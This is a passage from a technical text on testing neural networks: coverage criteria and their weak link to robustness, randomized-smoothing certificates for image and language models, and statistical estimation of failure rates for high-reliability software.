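Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how much a test differs from the training data. One version uses the distance between the neuron outputs for the test and those for training examples, and another estimates how likely such outputs are. To turn surprise into a coverage score, the tester chooses an upper limit u and divides the range from 0 to u into n equal buckets:

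surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test) / n.

With u = 2 and four buckets, tests with surprises of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 fill two buckets, so coverage is 50%.

Neural coverage, or NLC, is a layer-wise criterion by Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) that measures how widely the neuron outputs are spread and how they vary together. For each layer, it adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron's own variance:

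NLC = sum over layers of the sum over i and j of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Antidote or Placebo?* that this score, unlike the others, can fall when the suite grows. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 0 and 4, the variance is 4. Adding a test with an output of 2 lowers the variance to 2.67. A variant called NLC+ avoids this by accepting only tests that raise the score, but its result then depends on the order of the tests. It returns 4 for outputs in the order 0, 4, 2, because it rejects the last test, and 2.67 for the order 0, 2, 4, because it accepts all three.

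### A label change that no hidden neuron marks

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Suppose a classifier uses it to label an input "large" if |x| is at least 0.5 and "small" otherwise. Together, the test inputs 1 and −1 activate both hidden neurons, so neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 is 100%. But both inputs are labeled "large", so the tests don't check the change in label at |x| = 0.5 or any input labeled "small".

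The analogy with code fails here because the label doesn't jump where the hidden neurons switch. A program's output can jump at a branch. The hidden neurons in this network switch on or off at 0, where the output has only a kink, and the label jumps at 0.5 and −0.5.

Finer criteria such as k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) narrow the gap. If each neuron's training outputs ran from 0 to 1 and that range is divided into 10 sections (k = 10), the inputs 1 and −1 reach only two sections per neuron, so KMNC is 20%. Full coverage takes at least 18 tests, including some on both sides of 0.5. These tests could still miss a label that is wrong only for inputs between 0.42 and 0.44, because a test at 0.47 counts as covering the whole section from 0.4 to 0.5. In a larger network, tests could reach every section of every neuron but miss most combinations of sections.

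### Coverage and robustness in image models

In 2019, Li and colleagues compared test sets of natural images and found no correlation between coverage and the number of images that the network misclassified, as Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner recount in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022). Li and colleagues argued that the criteria may be too coarse to isolate deliberately altered inputs and too fine for natural errors, which are rare.

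Dong, Liu and colleagues carried out a much larger study in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 classifiers on handwritten digits or small colour photographs. They attacked each one with three methods and retrained it separately on each attack's results, producing 100 models in all. One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates a distance within which no change to an input changes the label the classifier gives it.

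They compared the measures with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score was between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, −0.29 means that the model with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Among the other criteria, only SNAC correlated positively with the score, but the correlation was weak and appeared only on the colour photographs.

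This comparison is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every model trained on a given data set. It shows that coverage does not identify robust models, but a tester needs to know whether a suite with higher coverage finds more failures in the same model.

More relevantly, they compared models before and after retraining, measuring how much the attack images raised coverage and how much retraining on those images raised robustness. They found no correlation between the two increases, except a negative one for top-k neuron coverage and the CLEVER score on the colour photographs. One family of networks often showed the opposite correlations from the others, so the relationship may depend on the model.

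Two studies in 2020 tested coverage as a guide for finding failures. When Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for neuron coverage to a gradient attack, it found fewer failures. Yan and colleagues found more failures with a gradient attack than with DeepHunter, a tool that alters images at random and uses coverage to choose which ones to keep. In the same study, retraining on images that raised coverage did not steadily improve the models.

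Yang and colleagues repeated the second of these studies with more models and higher-resolution images, for a total of four data sets and nine models. As an added control, they retrained models on two groups of altered images, only one of which raised coverage. The current model misclassified every image in both groups. They found no significant difference between the groups on 11 measures of model quality and of the attacks against it, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This result gives a developer no reason to select images by coverage, though it does not prove the groups equally useful. Gradient attacks again caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter.

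Retraining on gradient attacks did not repair the failures that DeepHunter found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell. The two methods therefore find different failures, which gives testers a reason to use both. However, the benefit may come from DeepHunter's rotations, blurs and brightness changes rather than its use of coverage.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues separated these two explanations for a network that detects people in crowds. They altered images and counted an altered image as a bug if it reduced the detector's precision to a set fraction of its original value. In some runs, they also required the altered image to raise neuron coverage, NBC or SNAC. They found several thousand bugs, and retraining on them improved precision by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the kind of robustness. They found no evidence that requiring higher coverage helped.

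Feng and colleagues suggest that testers should instead begin with the inputs about which the model is least certain. If the model gives the labels probabilities p₁ to p_N, their score is

1 − (p₁² + … + p_N²).

DeepGini ranks test inputs by the model's uncertainty, scoring each input as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. DeepGini reports that testing the highest-scoring inputs first finds misclassified inputs sooner than ordering them by coverage does, and that retraining on those inputs improves the model more. The method needs only the model's outputs. Its weakness is that inputs the model misclassifies with high confidence are tested last.

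### Criteria based on decision paths

Proponents of coverage replied that the early criteria counted the wrong things. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, argue that a criterion should follow the network's decision logic, as branch coverage follows a program's. Their neuron path coverage works backwards from the predicted label's score, dividing it among the neurons in each layer according to their contribution. The neurons that contribute most in each layer form a critical path. The method groups similar paths from the training data, then checks whether a test follows a new path or a familiar path with different neuron outputs.

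When Xie and colleagues blocked the neurons on these paths, an average of 98.9% of predictions changed. This shows that the paths matter to the network's decisions, but not that covering more of them finds more failures. Their other results address the criticisms more directly. The criterion could distinguish test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors. Li and colleagues had found that earlier criteria could not do this. The criterion also gave lower scores to test sets whose predicted labels were concentrated in a few classes.

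To use this criterion, the tester needs full access to the network and a method for attributing its output to individual neurons. Ren and colleagues consider this often impractical and left the criterion out of their study.

### Transformer language models

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on language models, mainly BERT, T5 and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The criteria were neuron coverage, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, NLC, NLC+ and causality-aware coverage, which estimates how many of the network's connections the tests show to have a causal effect. Varying the thresholds and numbers of sections produced 11 versions of these criteria, or 33 configurations across three models.

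The researchers took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made small changes to them, such as misspelling a word. They counted a changed text as an error if the model's label flipped and as noise if it didn't. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" left the label the same, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped it. They then added each kind of text to the original set and compared the increases in coverage.

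Adding errors from one attack raised BERT's boundary coverage from 49.6% to 70.1%. Across models of BERT's type, errors raised this measure by an average of 19.8 percentage points, but noise raised it by 19.3, so nearly all of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

The study reports as its main figure that errors added only 0.32% more coverage than noise did, although its results section also gives 0.28%. The 33 published differences average 0.23 percentage points. Any of these differences is too small to help a tester. Of the 26 comparisons in which coverage changed, 16 were statistically significant, so the difference is not pure chance, but none of those 16 involved NLC or NLC+.

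The criteria were much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 varied texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample many times. A good criterion should score the varied texts highest, a large set of near-copies lower, and a smaller set of near-copies lowest. They report the correct order in 26 of 33 configurations, although in one of these, NLC+ on T5, the published scores are in the wrong order by 0.002. NBC, SNAC and causality-aware coverage ordered the sets correctly every time. Neuron coverage with a low threshold often failed because nearly every neuron was already active, and NLC and NLC+ were unreliable.

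They also compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. The criteria ranked the three sets correctly in 30 of 33 configurations.

Part of each ranking is easy to get right, because a larger suite tends to score higher on most of these criteria whatever it contains. The informative comparisons are between the varied texts and the large set of near-copies, and between suites of the same size that cover one class or two. The criteria usually ranked these correctly too. However, a tester who knows the classes can check their balance by counting labels.

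The last experiment used coverage to guide the creation of new tests. The program altered 1,000 starting texts to produce 10,000 new ones, and further altered those that raised coverage. The table shows how many of the 10,000 flipped the label.

| Guidance | Texts that flipped the label | Time for coverage guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
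| NBC | 1,815 | 115 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

Combining the three criteria raised the share from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, as the abstract states. The introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of the results. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts, which could easily be due to chance.

Whether the combined gain is worth the time depends partly on how fast the system runs. At the rate random changes find failures, finding another 456 would take about 2,870 more texts. If the 265 seconds are all extra time, random changes would do at least as well on a system that can create and run a text in less than 0.09 seconds. For translation and summarisation, the three criteria together took over two hours and increased the loss in BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference, from 7.11% to 10.65%.

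The results were similar for models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters. Most current language models are far larger, and measuring coverage takes more computation as the number of neurons grows. The study used misspellings and word changes, so it does not show whether coverage would detect hidden instructions in a prompt. Ren and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Regions of input and scenarios

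A tester can also count the situations that a system has to handle instead of its internal parts. This requires no access to the code or the neurons. For an automated car, the list might contain four kinds of weather, three light levels, five types of road and four kinds of other road user, which make 240 combinations. Twenty tests can cover every pair of conditions from different categories, and this is the minimum because road types and road users alone form 20 pairs.

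Gaps in the coverage of a list of situations are easier to act on than gaps in neuron coverage. A tester who finds that no test took place in snow at night knows what to test next, which is not clear from finding that one neuron never exceeded 0.75. For a language model, the list might combine tasks, languages and prompt formats. A coverage score cannot show whether the list includes every situation that matters, which is a question of validation.

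A passed test checks only part of its region. In the two-tree lending model, tests at incomes of 4.9 and 5.2 cover the bands from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 but miss the rejections between 5 and 5.1. The tester can avoid this by taking the bands from the model's thresholds. With a neural network, the tester has no such list of thresholds and has to choose the regions from the specification and experience.

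Covering every region once also gives rare situations the same weight as common ones. If a car passes 19 of the 20 tests and fails only in snow at night, its failure rate on the road may be far below 5% in a warm country and far above it in an Arctic winter.

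## Averaging over random noise to obtain a smooth model

A developer can remove a system's jumps, which a tester usually has to accept, by replacing the system with one that runs the original on many randomly perturbed copies of each input and averages the outputs. The averaged system has a Lipschitz bound that depends only on the noise and the range of the outputs, so the developer doesn't have to derive it from the code. Proving that the averaged system's output stays the same near a given input is verification in the software engineer's sense, but the proof does not apply to the original system.

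### How noise turns a step into a slope

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the noise width. The step at 0.37 returns 1 whenever the input x plus the noise is at least 0.37. Its average output is the probability that this happens,

Φ((x − 0.37)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. This is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid. It is steepest at 0.37, where its slope is about 0.4/s. With a noise width of 0.05 the Lipschitz bound is 8, so a test with a margin of 0.25 covers every input within 0.031.

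The step is the worst case among systems with outputs between 0 and 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites a result by Levine and colleagues and by Salman and colleagues which implies that the bound 0.4/s holds for all such systems, however many inputs and jumps they have, as long as distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

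### Refining the averaged output

Refinement studies work again on the averaged output if the grid is fine enough to resolve the slope. The table shows the trapezoid rule's results for the integral from 0 to 0.4, with errors in brackets.

| Cells | Step without noise | Noise width 0.005 | Noise width 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0500 (0.0200) | 0.0500 (0.0200) | 0.04440 (0.00596) |
| 8 | 0.0250 (−0.0050) | 0.0250 (−0.0050) | 0.03984 (0.00140) |
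| 16 | 0.0375 (0.0075) | 0.0335 (0.0035) | 0.03878 (0.00035) |
| Extrapolated, p = 2 | 0.0417 (0.0117) | 0.0364 (0.0064) | 0.03843 (0.00000) |
| Exact | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.03843 |

With a noise width of 0.05, halving the cell size divides the error by about four, and extrapolation removes nearly all of the remaining error. With a noise width of 0.005, almost the whole rise occurs within a distance of 0.02, less than one cell of the finest grid, so the results are nearly as erratic as those for the bare step. The grid spacing therefore needs to be well below the noise width.

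The study estimates only the error in the averaged quantity, which converges to 0.0384 in the last column, while the integral of the original step is 0.03. Further refinement would not reveal this difference, because the noise causes it. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the two integrals are almost equal, because the slope adds as much below 0.37 as it removes above.

These figures also assume that the user knows the average exactly. With 100 noisy runs at each grid point, the random error in the 16-cell result would be about 0.002, twice the change from the previous grid. Using the same 100 noise values at every point does not solve the problem, because the average is then a step function with 100 small jumps.

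### Smoothing a program from its code

In *Smooth Interpretation*, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama (2010) applied the same averaging to ordinary programs. They answered Parnas's claim that software functions are not continuous by approximating those functions with smooth ones. They rejected random sampling because nobody knows how to guarantee that the samples include the executions that matter most. For example, a branch that runs once in a million executions and returns 10 million adds 10 to the average, but 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it.

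Their method instead passes a probability distribution through the code. At a branch, it splits the distribution according to the probability of each outcome, then combines the two parts where the branches meet again. It approximates the results with mixtures of bell curves because the exact distributions soon become too complicated.

The team smoothed programs to find good settings for controllers. In a small example, a program returns −2 if two inputs are both positive and 0 otherwise. If a search for the lowest output starts just outside the positive region, it has no slope to follow, but the smoothed program slopes down towards that region. The team tuned a gear shift, a thermostat and a wheel controller in this way, and reports that the same search failed without smoothing. The approximation is good enough for this use because the developer can test the chosen settings on the original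 program, but a certificate needs a strict bound.

### Majority votes over noisy copies

A classifier's labels can't be averaged, so randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. In the resulting smoothed model, each label's share of the votes changes gradually as the input changes, but the returned label still changes abruptly where two labels tie for the most votes.

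Cohen and colleagues certify a label in four steps:

1. The program classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and picks the most common label.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count upwards, because the program chose the label for being common among them.
3. From the count, it computes a lower confidence bound p on the label's true probability. The chance that the bound is too high is at most 0.001.
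4. If p is 1/2 or less, the program abstains. Otherwise it returns the label and the radius R = s × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number z for which Φ(z) = p.

The smoothed model then gives the same label to every input within Euclidean distance R. With a noise width of 0.5, a lower bound of 0.9 gives an R of 0.64, and a lower bound of 0.99 gives an R of 1.16. To get a lower bound of 0.9, about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies have to get the same label.

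The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so the method works for tree ensembles and quantized networks as well as for ordinary networks. The classifier's output may even vary randomly from run to run, provided that the variation is independent between copies and its probabilities depend only on the input.

### Why the radius formula holds

Suppose the classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x and label B to the rest. Moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of copies by r. The tester knows how many copies get label B but not where they are, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which label B covers the places furthest along the direction of the move. The moved cloud reaches those places much more often than the original cloud did.

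In this arrangement a flat boundary separates the labels, at right angles to the move and at a distance of s × Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests, proves that no other arrangement is worse. Along the direction of the move, the classifier is now a step function. After the move the boundary is closer by r, so A's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s).

A is guaranteed more than half of the votes as long as the size of the move, r, is less than the radius, s × Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and s = 0.5, a move of 0.4 leaves A with at least 68% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 may reduce its share to 50%.

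No formula based only on p and s can give a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary is consistent with both numbers. Smoothing doesn't change any of that classifier's labels, and the radius is exactly the distance to its boundary.

### Sample size and the largest radius

The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree and the error probability is 0.001, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. The radius is then 3.8 times the noise width, even if the original classifier gives every possible input the same label. A radius of 4 noise widths takes about 218,000 agreeing copies, and 5 takes about 24 million.

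More noise raises this limit but makes classification harder. The table shows results from Cohen and colleagues on 500 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They trained each classifier on noisy images, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without a required radius | Best noise width |
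|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 levels each. At the time, no other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

### Replacing, masking and deleting words

Smoothing for text cannot add Gaussian noise to words, so it uses other random changes. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, randomly replaced words with synonyms. Unlike interval bounds over word substitutions, this method requires only the model's outputs, so they could certify BERT. They believed this was the first certification of a language model that large.

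Random masking hides words instead. If an attacker alters five words and the program hides each word with probability 0.9, it hides all five 59% of the time, and the attack cannot affect the model's output on those copies. However, the model sees only about a tenth of the text. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for an earlier masking method, RanMASK, on news topics. Masking 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a median certified radius of one word, while masking 90% gave 91.1% accuracy and a radius of five words.

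Masking keeps the length of the text fixed, so it covers replaced words but not added or removed ones. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, showed that random deletion covers all three. Suppose the program deletes each word with probability q, and an attacker makes r edits. With probability q^r, the program deletes every word that the edits touched, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore lower a label's share of the votes by at most 1 − q^r, and the label keeps its majority as long as

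p − (1 − q^r) > 1/2.

With p = 0.99 and q = 0.9, the label keeps at least 52% of the votes after six edits, but its share may fall to 47% after seven, so the radius is six. More samples cannot increase the radius, because even with p = 1 the label's share could fall below half after seven edits.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a file's bytes. The smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 byte edits, with on the order of 1,000 runs per file. Checking every variant of a file within that radius would take more than 10^308 runs. Under a majority vote, the formula gives this radius only if the program deletes at least 99.46% of the bytes, which leaves at most about 5,400 bytes of a one-megabyte file.

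### Adjusting deletion to the length of a text

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko et al., 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that roughly the same number of words remains across texts. A variant, AdaptDel+, also tunes that number separately for each range of lengths. The table shows the paper's results for RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on detecting unreliable news in articles averaging 270 words.

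| Method | Accuracy | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 99.2% | None |
| Masking 90% (replaced words only) | 97.9% | 4.8 words |
| Deleting 90% | 98.2% | 4.9 words |
| AdaptDel | 97.9% | 5.7 words |
| AdaptDel+ | 95.1% | 10.7 words |

They highlight an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that a typical certificate covers. On this data set, 29 orders of magnitude correspond to about six more words, because each extra edit greatly multiplies the number of possible texts.

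The method does much worse when the task depends on details. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, accuracy fell from 69% to between 56% and 59%, and the mean radius stayed below one word. Each certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.1% in the ImageNet experiments.

The AdaptDel paper acknowledges that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning, so a certificate can also cover edits that should change the label.

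### Generated text and mixed inputs

Voting requires a fixed set of labels, but a language model can give a different text for every noisy copy of its input. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a classifier to sort the outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless, and certify the category. Their guarantee requires a known limit on how often the classifier is wrong.

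SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, changes random characters in copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the answers. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains that the original guarantee assumed a malicious suffix always fails once at least k of its characters change. The paper replaces this assumption with an experimental estimate of the probability that the attack fails. Both guarantees are weaker than a certificate because they depend on how attacks behave.

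*CluCERT* (2025) is meant to reduce the number of runs needed to certify large language models. It computes the radius on filtered text. To cover the text a user typed, the proof would also have to show that an attacker cannot change what the filter keeps.

Some systems read text and images together, and an attacker may change both. Suppose the worst permitted change to either the image or the text alone would lower a label's share from 90% to 60%. A separate certificate for each type of change would be valid, but the two changes together could bring the share below half. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a single certificate that covers both.

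The discrete part is difficult because the proof requires ranking the noisy copies by how much more likely the attack makes each one. With words there are only finitely many ranks, often with ties, so the bound comes from sorting cases rather than from a formula like Φ⁻¹. Adding Gaussian noise to the image makes the ranking continuous, so one threshold is enough.

Delattre and colleagues apply this to memes in which the picture and the caption are each harmless but the combination is not. Their filter flags an input if more than a small share t of the noisy copies look unsafe. For the image alone, the radius becomes

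s × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, lowering t from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28. The filter also raises more false alarms, since it now flags harmless inputs that look unsafe in only 11% of copies.

### The certificate covers only the smoothed model

The two-tree lending model rejects only incomes from 5 to just below 5.1. With a noise width of 0.1, at most 38% of the noisy copies of any income fall in that band, so the smoothed model approves everyone. The original model rejects an applicant at 5.05, but the formula certifies the smoothed model's approval within a radius of 0.03 around that income.

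Here smoothing happens to repair a glitch, but it would also erase a narrow band that the specification requires. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) describes smoothing as unsuitable where the output has to match the original model, as in simulations of physical systems. In other cases, a developer can deploy the smoothed model, so that every user's input goes through the vote and the certificate applies to the system in use.

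Everyday predictions need fewer copies than certificates do. With 100 copies per image, the ImageNet model took 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can make the model abstain more often by moving the input, within the certified radius, to where the vote is close. A system that uses smoothing therefore needs a safe response when the model abstains.

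### Noise and accuracy

One way to limit the loss of accuracy is to remove the noise before classifying. Recent methods do this with diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the errors such a denoiser tends to make. It reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at radius 1.25 on handwritten digits, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method.

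The best noise width also varies between images. Choosing it for each image without further restriction would invalidate the proof, because a small change to the image could change the width and therefore the vote. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate still holds if the width is constant within the certified radius. A second smoothed model, which has its own radius, chooses the width, and the reported radius is the smaller of the two. The two error probabilities add up. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) was 15.7% higher in relative terms than with earlier adaptive methods, and the paper reports a 17.1% advantage on ImageNet. Each prediction took about 60% more computation.

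### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) attributes this time to the structure of the method, which starts from scratch on every input, and proposes training a model to estimate the radius instead.

Seferis and colleagues report that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples reduces the radius only slightly. This is roughly right for moderately confident predictions. If 90% of copies agree and the noise width is 0.5, cutting the samples from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the radius from 0.63 to 0.56. But if all copies agree, the radius falls further, from 1.91 to 1.23.

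*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, measured as the sum of all changes to the input, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These figures are not directly comparable, because the formula treats the network as linear around each input, an assumption that ordinary smoothing does not need. A linear approximation cannot account for a jump in the output a short distance away.

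*LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound, objects that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The first objection is fair for a system that issues thousands of certificates, but the second is overstated. When all copies agree, reducing the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% takes only twice as many samples for the same radius.

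### Many inputs

The radius formula does not contain the number of inputs, d, but d matters when the specification limits each input separately. If every input changes by the same amount, a Euclidean radius R allows each to change by at most R/√d. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, so a radius of 1.0 allows each to change by 0.0026. One brightness level is 0.0039, so the certificate doesn't cover brightening every pixel by a single level.

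Other kinds of noise would not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies distances calculated by raising the size of each coordinate's change to a power k, adding the results and taking the k-th root. Euclidean distance has k = 2, and as k grows the distance approaches the largest single change. For k above 2, the paper proves for a wide class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/k) as the number of input dimensions d grows. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.

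It is less clear whether Euclidean radii also shrink. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that they do, citing an upper limit of 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. But Gaussian noise of width s in d dimensions has a length of about s × √d, so if s is fixed, the limit stays near 5s as d grows.

In practice, the classifier has to cope with noise much longer than the radius it can certify. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) considers a classifier with a million inputs, where the noise is about 1,000 noise widths long and the certified radius is at most about 4 noise widths. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

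That reply fails for labels that apply only in a small region. Suppose a label is correct only within a distance of 1 of a point in 10,000 dimensions. Noise of width 0.02 has a length of about 2, so nearly every noisy copy lands outside the region, and the smoothed model never returns the label, even at the centre. To keep the label, the developer must reduce the noise width to about 0.01, which limits the radius to about 0.04 with 100,000 samples. Reducing the number of inputs before adding the noise avoids some of this loss. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), such methods improve the guarantees in theory by using the fact that real data often vary in far fewer ways than they have inputs.

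## Estimating failure rates by sampling

The bound that randomized smoothing gives on a label's share of the votes is valid for any classifier. A tester can use the same statistics on the original system by drawing inputs at random from those it will meet in use and counting the failures. The share that fail estimates the failure rate, which is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution produces a failure. Comparing this rate with a limit in the specification is verification in the software engineer's sense. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call it validation and warn that nobody can assume continuity when doing it for software, but sampling doesn't need that assumption.

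### The standard error

Count each failed test as 1 and each passed test as 0. If the failure rate is p, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent results add up, so the average of n results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Its standard error, which is the typical distance from the true rate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

This formula depends only on p and n. If a program fails on 2% of inputs, 10,000 tests will produce about 200 failures, give or take 14. This is true whether the failures fill one band or a million separate slivers, and whether the program has one input variable or ten.

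Sampling converges slowly. Halving the error takes four times as many tests, and one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many. For a smooth function of one input, a second-order refinement study is far more efficient. Rare failures also require many tests to measure, because the relative error in the estimated failure rate is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures. Estimating a rate to within about 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means 5,000 tests at a rate of 2% and 100 million at a rate of one in a million.

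### What the formula assumes

The formula requires independent draws. A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second receives 36,000 inputs an hour, but they may represent only a few different situations. Bishop's drifting inputs, for example, can stay away from a large defect for a long time, so such a record can be misleading.

The tester also has to state the distribution of inputs. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of daytime inputs and 2% of night-time inputs. Its failure rate is 0.29% for a user who works at night 10% of the time, and 1.05% for one who works at night half the time. A tester who has measured the two rates separately can calculate the overall rate for any mix of daytime and night-time inputs, if nothing else differs between the users. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no general way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

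The verdict on each test has to be reliable too. If a checking program rejects one correct answer in 1,000, a perfect system will appear to have a failure rate of 0.1%. If the checker misses half of all failures, the true failure rate is twice the measured one.

Finally, the system must not change during the tests. Repairing a fault creates a new program, and earlier tests are only indirect evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. Taking more samples does not solve any of these problems. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes Bayesian error estimates for language models and acknowledges that they cover the uncertainty from finite samples but not a biased data set, a shift in the inputs or faulty marking rules.

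### Tests without a failure

If all n tests pass, the estimated rate is zero and so is the estimated standard error, which is clearly too optimistic. The tester can instead ask which failure rates would make such a clean result unlikely. A system with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

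If a system passes all 3,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.001. If it fails one of n tests, the limit is about 4.74/n, so the tester needs about 4,740 tests to support the same claim.

The 95% confidence level means that a tester who uses this method on many systems will set the limit too low for at most 5% of them. It is not the chance that this particular system's failure rate is below 0.001, which also depends on what the tester believed about the system beforehand.

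### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

If a system fails at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 342,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 34 years.

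Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 1.14 million years before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is not enough for a precise estimate.

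The statistical strength of a test depends on the number of independent inputs rather than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same requirement after about 1.3 years of testing, if the tester could run each input in a tenth of a second. Testing at that speed would save no time for a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second, because the test would run in real time.

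Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about the simulator and the checking program then matter more than the number of tests. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10 million, and a later British reactor proposal set the limit at one in a billion. Testing to these limits would take 30 million demands without a failure for Sizewell B and 3 billion for the later design.

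### Evidence other than failure-free tests

An engineer who trusts a system before testing it can combine that prior evidence with the test results using Bayes' rule. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, that observer's probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

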